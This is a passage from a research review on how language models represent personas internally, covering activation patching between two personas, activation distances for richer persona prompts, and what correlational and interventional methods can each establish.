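- Value alignment is the cosine with Priya's value vectors minus the cosine with the nurse's, in the replaced layers.
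- The layer 28 score is positive if the residual stream is closer to Priya's average than to the nurse's, using the ten directions that best separated personas in the team's earlier 30-persona study.
- Priya markers are phrases such as "um" and "oh no", per 100 words.
- Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Layers replaced | Value alignment | Layer 28 score | Priya markers | Lexical diversity |
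|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

Value alignment is high partly because the values in the replaced layers are Priya's own, so their cosine with hers is exactly 1. An alignment of 0.89 only means that the two personas' values had an average cosine of 0.11 before the replacement. The layer 28 scores are more informative. Three of them are nearly equal, yet lexical diversity ranges from 0.39 to 0.77, and the replacement with the highest score produced the most repetitive text.

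A score based on ten directions that separate personas may not register repetition, so equal scores don't mean that the full activations were equal. The count of Priya markers is also flawed, because it includes the phrase "three months". Replacing every layer made the model write "three months, three months, three months", so broken text can be counted as a stronger persona.

Priya's cache also contained the words she had already generated, which could account for the shift at layer 28. To check, Sun and colleagues ran the same tokens through the model under both personas, so only the system prompt differed. The score stayed almost the same for layers 9 to 20, at 3.60, but fell to 2.42 for layers 21 to 31, so those words explain only part of the shift.

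The study covers one model, one question and one pair of personas, which the researchers chose for being unusually far apart. It provides a counterexample to the idea that equal persona scores guarantee equal text, but it is too small to establish how often the text differs when the scores are equal.

### Whether richer personas are further apart

Developers of simulated populations often assume that adding detail makes a persona more distinct and realistic. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They started with personas that specified only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. For each persona, they averaged the final-layer activations over its replies to a fixed set of questions, then calculated the mean Euclidean distance between personas.

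| Model | Age and gender | Plus education | Plus decision style | Plus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 |

Richer personas were closer together, and the drop in distance was larger after instruction tuning. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, because the distance in the tuned Qwen model showed no downward trend when the researchers described the same attributes in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens. But the distance did vary between 9.9 and 15.4, so the format of a persona can matter almost as much as its content.

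They also found that rewording all the personas barely changed the mean distance between them. But they don't report a noise floor, the distance between two wordings of the same persona, so it's unclear how much of the remaining distance between the richest personas comes from wording.

The link between activation distance and simulation quality is weaker. Simple personas predicted real behaviour better than detailed customer profiles did. When the task was to predict which marketing emails would get many clicks, age-and-gender personas were right 70.0% of the time and the profiles 58.6%. For engagement with brands' social media posts, the simple personas scored 61% to 62% and the profiles 47% to 54%. But only the profiles described a brand's typical customers, so the two differed in more than their level of detail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also don't report activation distances for the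 personas in these tests.

They also tested whether groups of people who disagree strongly get different answers from the model. Across three tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. They deliberately picked pairs with large disagreements, and leaving out pairs that agree tends to weaken a correlation. This test compares only answers, not activations, so it doesn't show whether activation distance predicts the quality of a simulation.

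The most direct comparison uses personas built from combinations of attributes for which the models matched human answers well or badly. In the 72B Qwen model, ten personas from the good combinations were 15.78 apart on average, and ten from the bad ones were 5.88 apart. This suggests that greater distance goes with closer matches to human answers. However, the search for good combinations considered how different the models' answers were as well as how accurate they were, so it may have favoured personas that were far apart.

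### What correlation and intervention can each establish

A correlation across prompts, like the one Kwon and colleagues found, can justify using similarity to screen prompts. A developer could score thousands of prompts without generating any replies and test only the highest-scoring ones. This can work whether or not similarity causes the behaviour, as long as the new prompts resemble the ones used to establish the correlation.

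Correlations across models, such as the one Usama and Chang found between affected layers and varied replies, are weaker evidence because they don't compare prompts within one model. Models that behave differently can also have similar arrangements of activations. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.813 between the arrangements of 21 emotions in a Qwen model and a Llama model. On a measure of how readily a model gives in about what is true, Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20. There was no strong reason to expect emotions to determine this trait, but the example shows that a high RSA score between two models doesn't imply that they behave similarly in general.

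Changing the prompt, as in Robbani's identity swap, measures the text's total effect on the answer. Because it alters activations throughout the model, it can't show which of them mattered. Patching, as in the tests by Usama and Chang, and steering, as in Izawa and colleagues' work on attention layers, can show this. A positive result still needs to be compared with the effect of an equally large change that lacks the persona's structure, such as Robbani's shuffled vector. If the result is negative, the model may still have the same information elsewhere.

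To turn the capitals experiment into an intervention, a researcher could take a prompt that rarely produces capitals and, at a middle layer, add the mean activation under the training prompt minus the mean under this prompt. As controls, they would add a random vector of the same length and a vector pointing towards a neutral prompt. If only the first addition brings the capitals back, moving the activations towards the training prompt is enough to cause the behaviour. Subtracting the same difference under the training prompt would test whether the behaviour depends on it. The experiment would be much less informative at layer 27, because a vector added there could make the first word uppercase without affecting anything else the model had learned.
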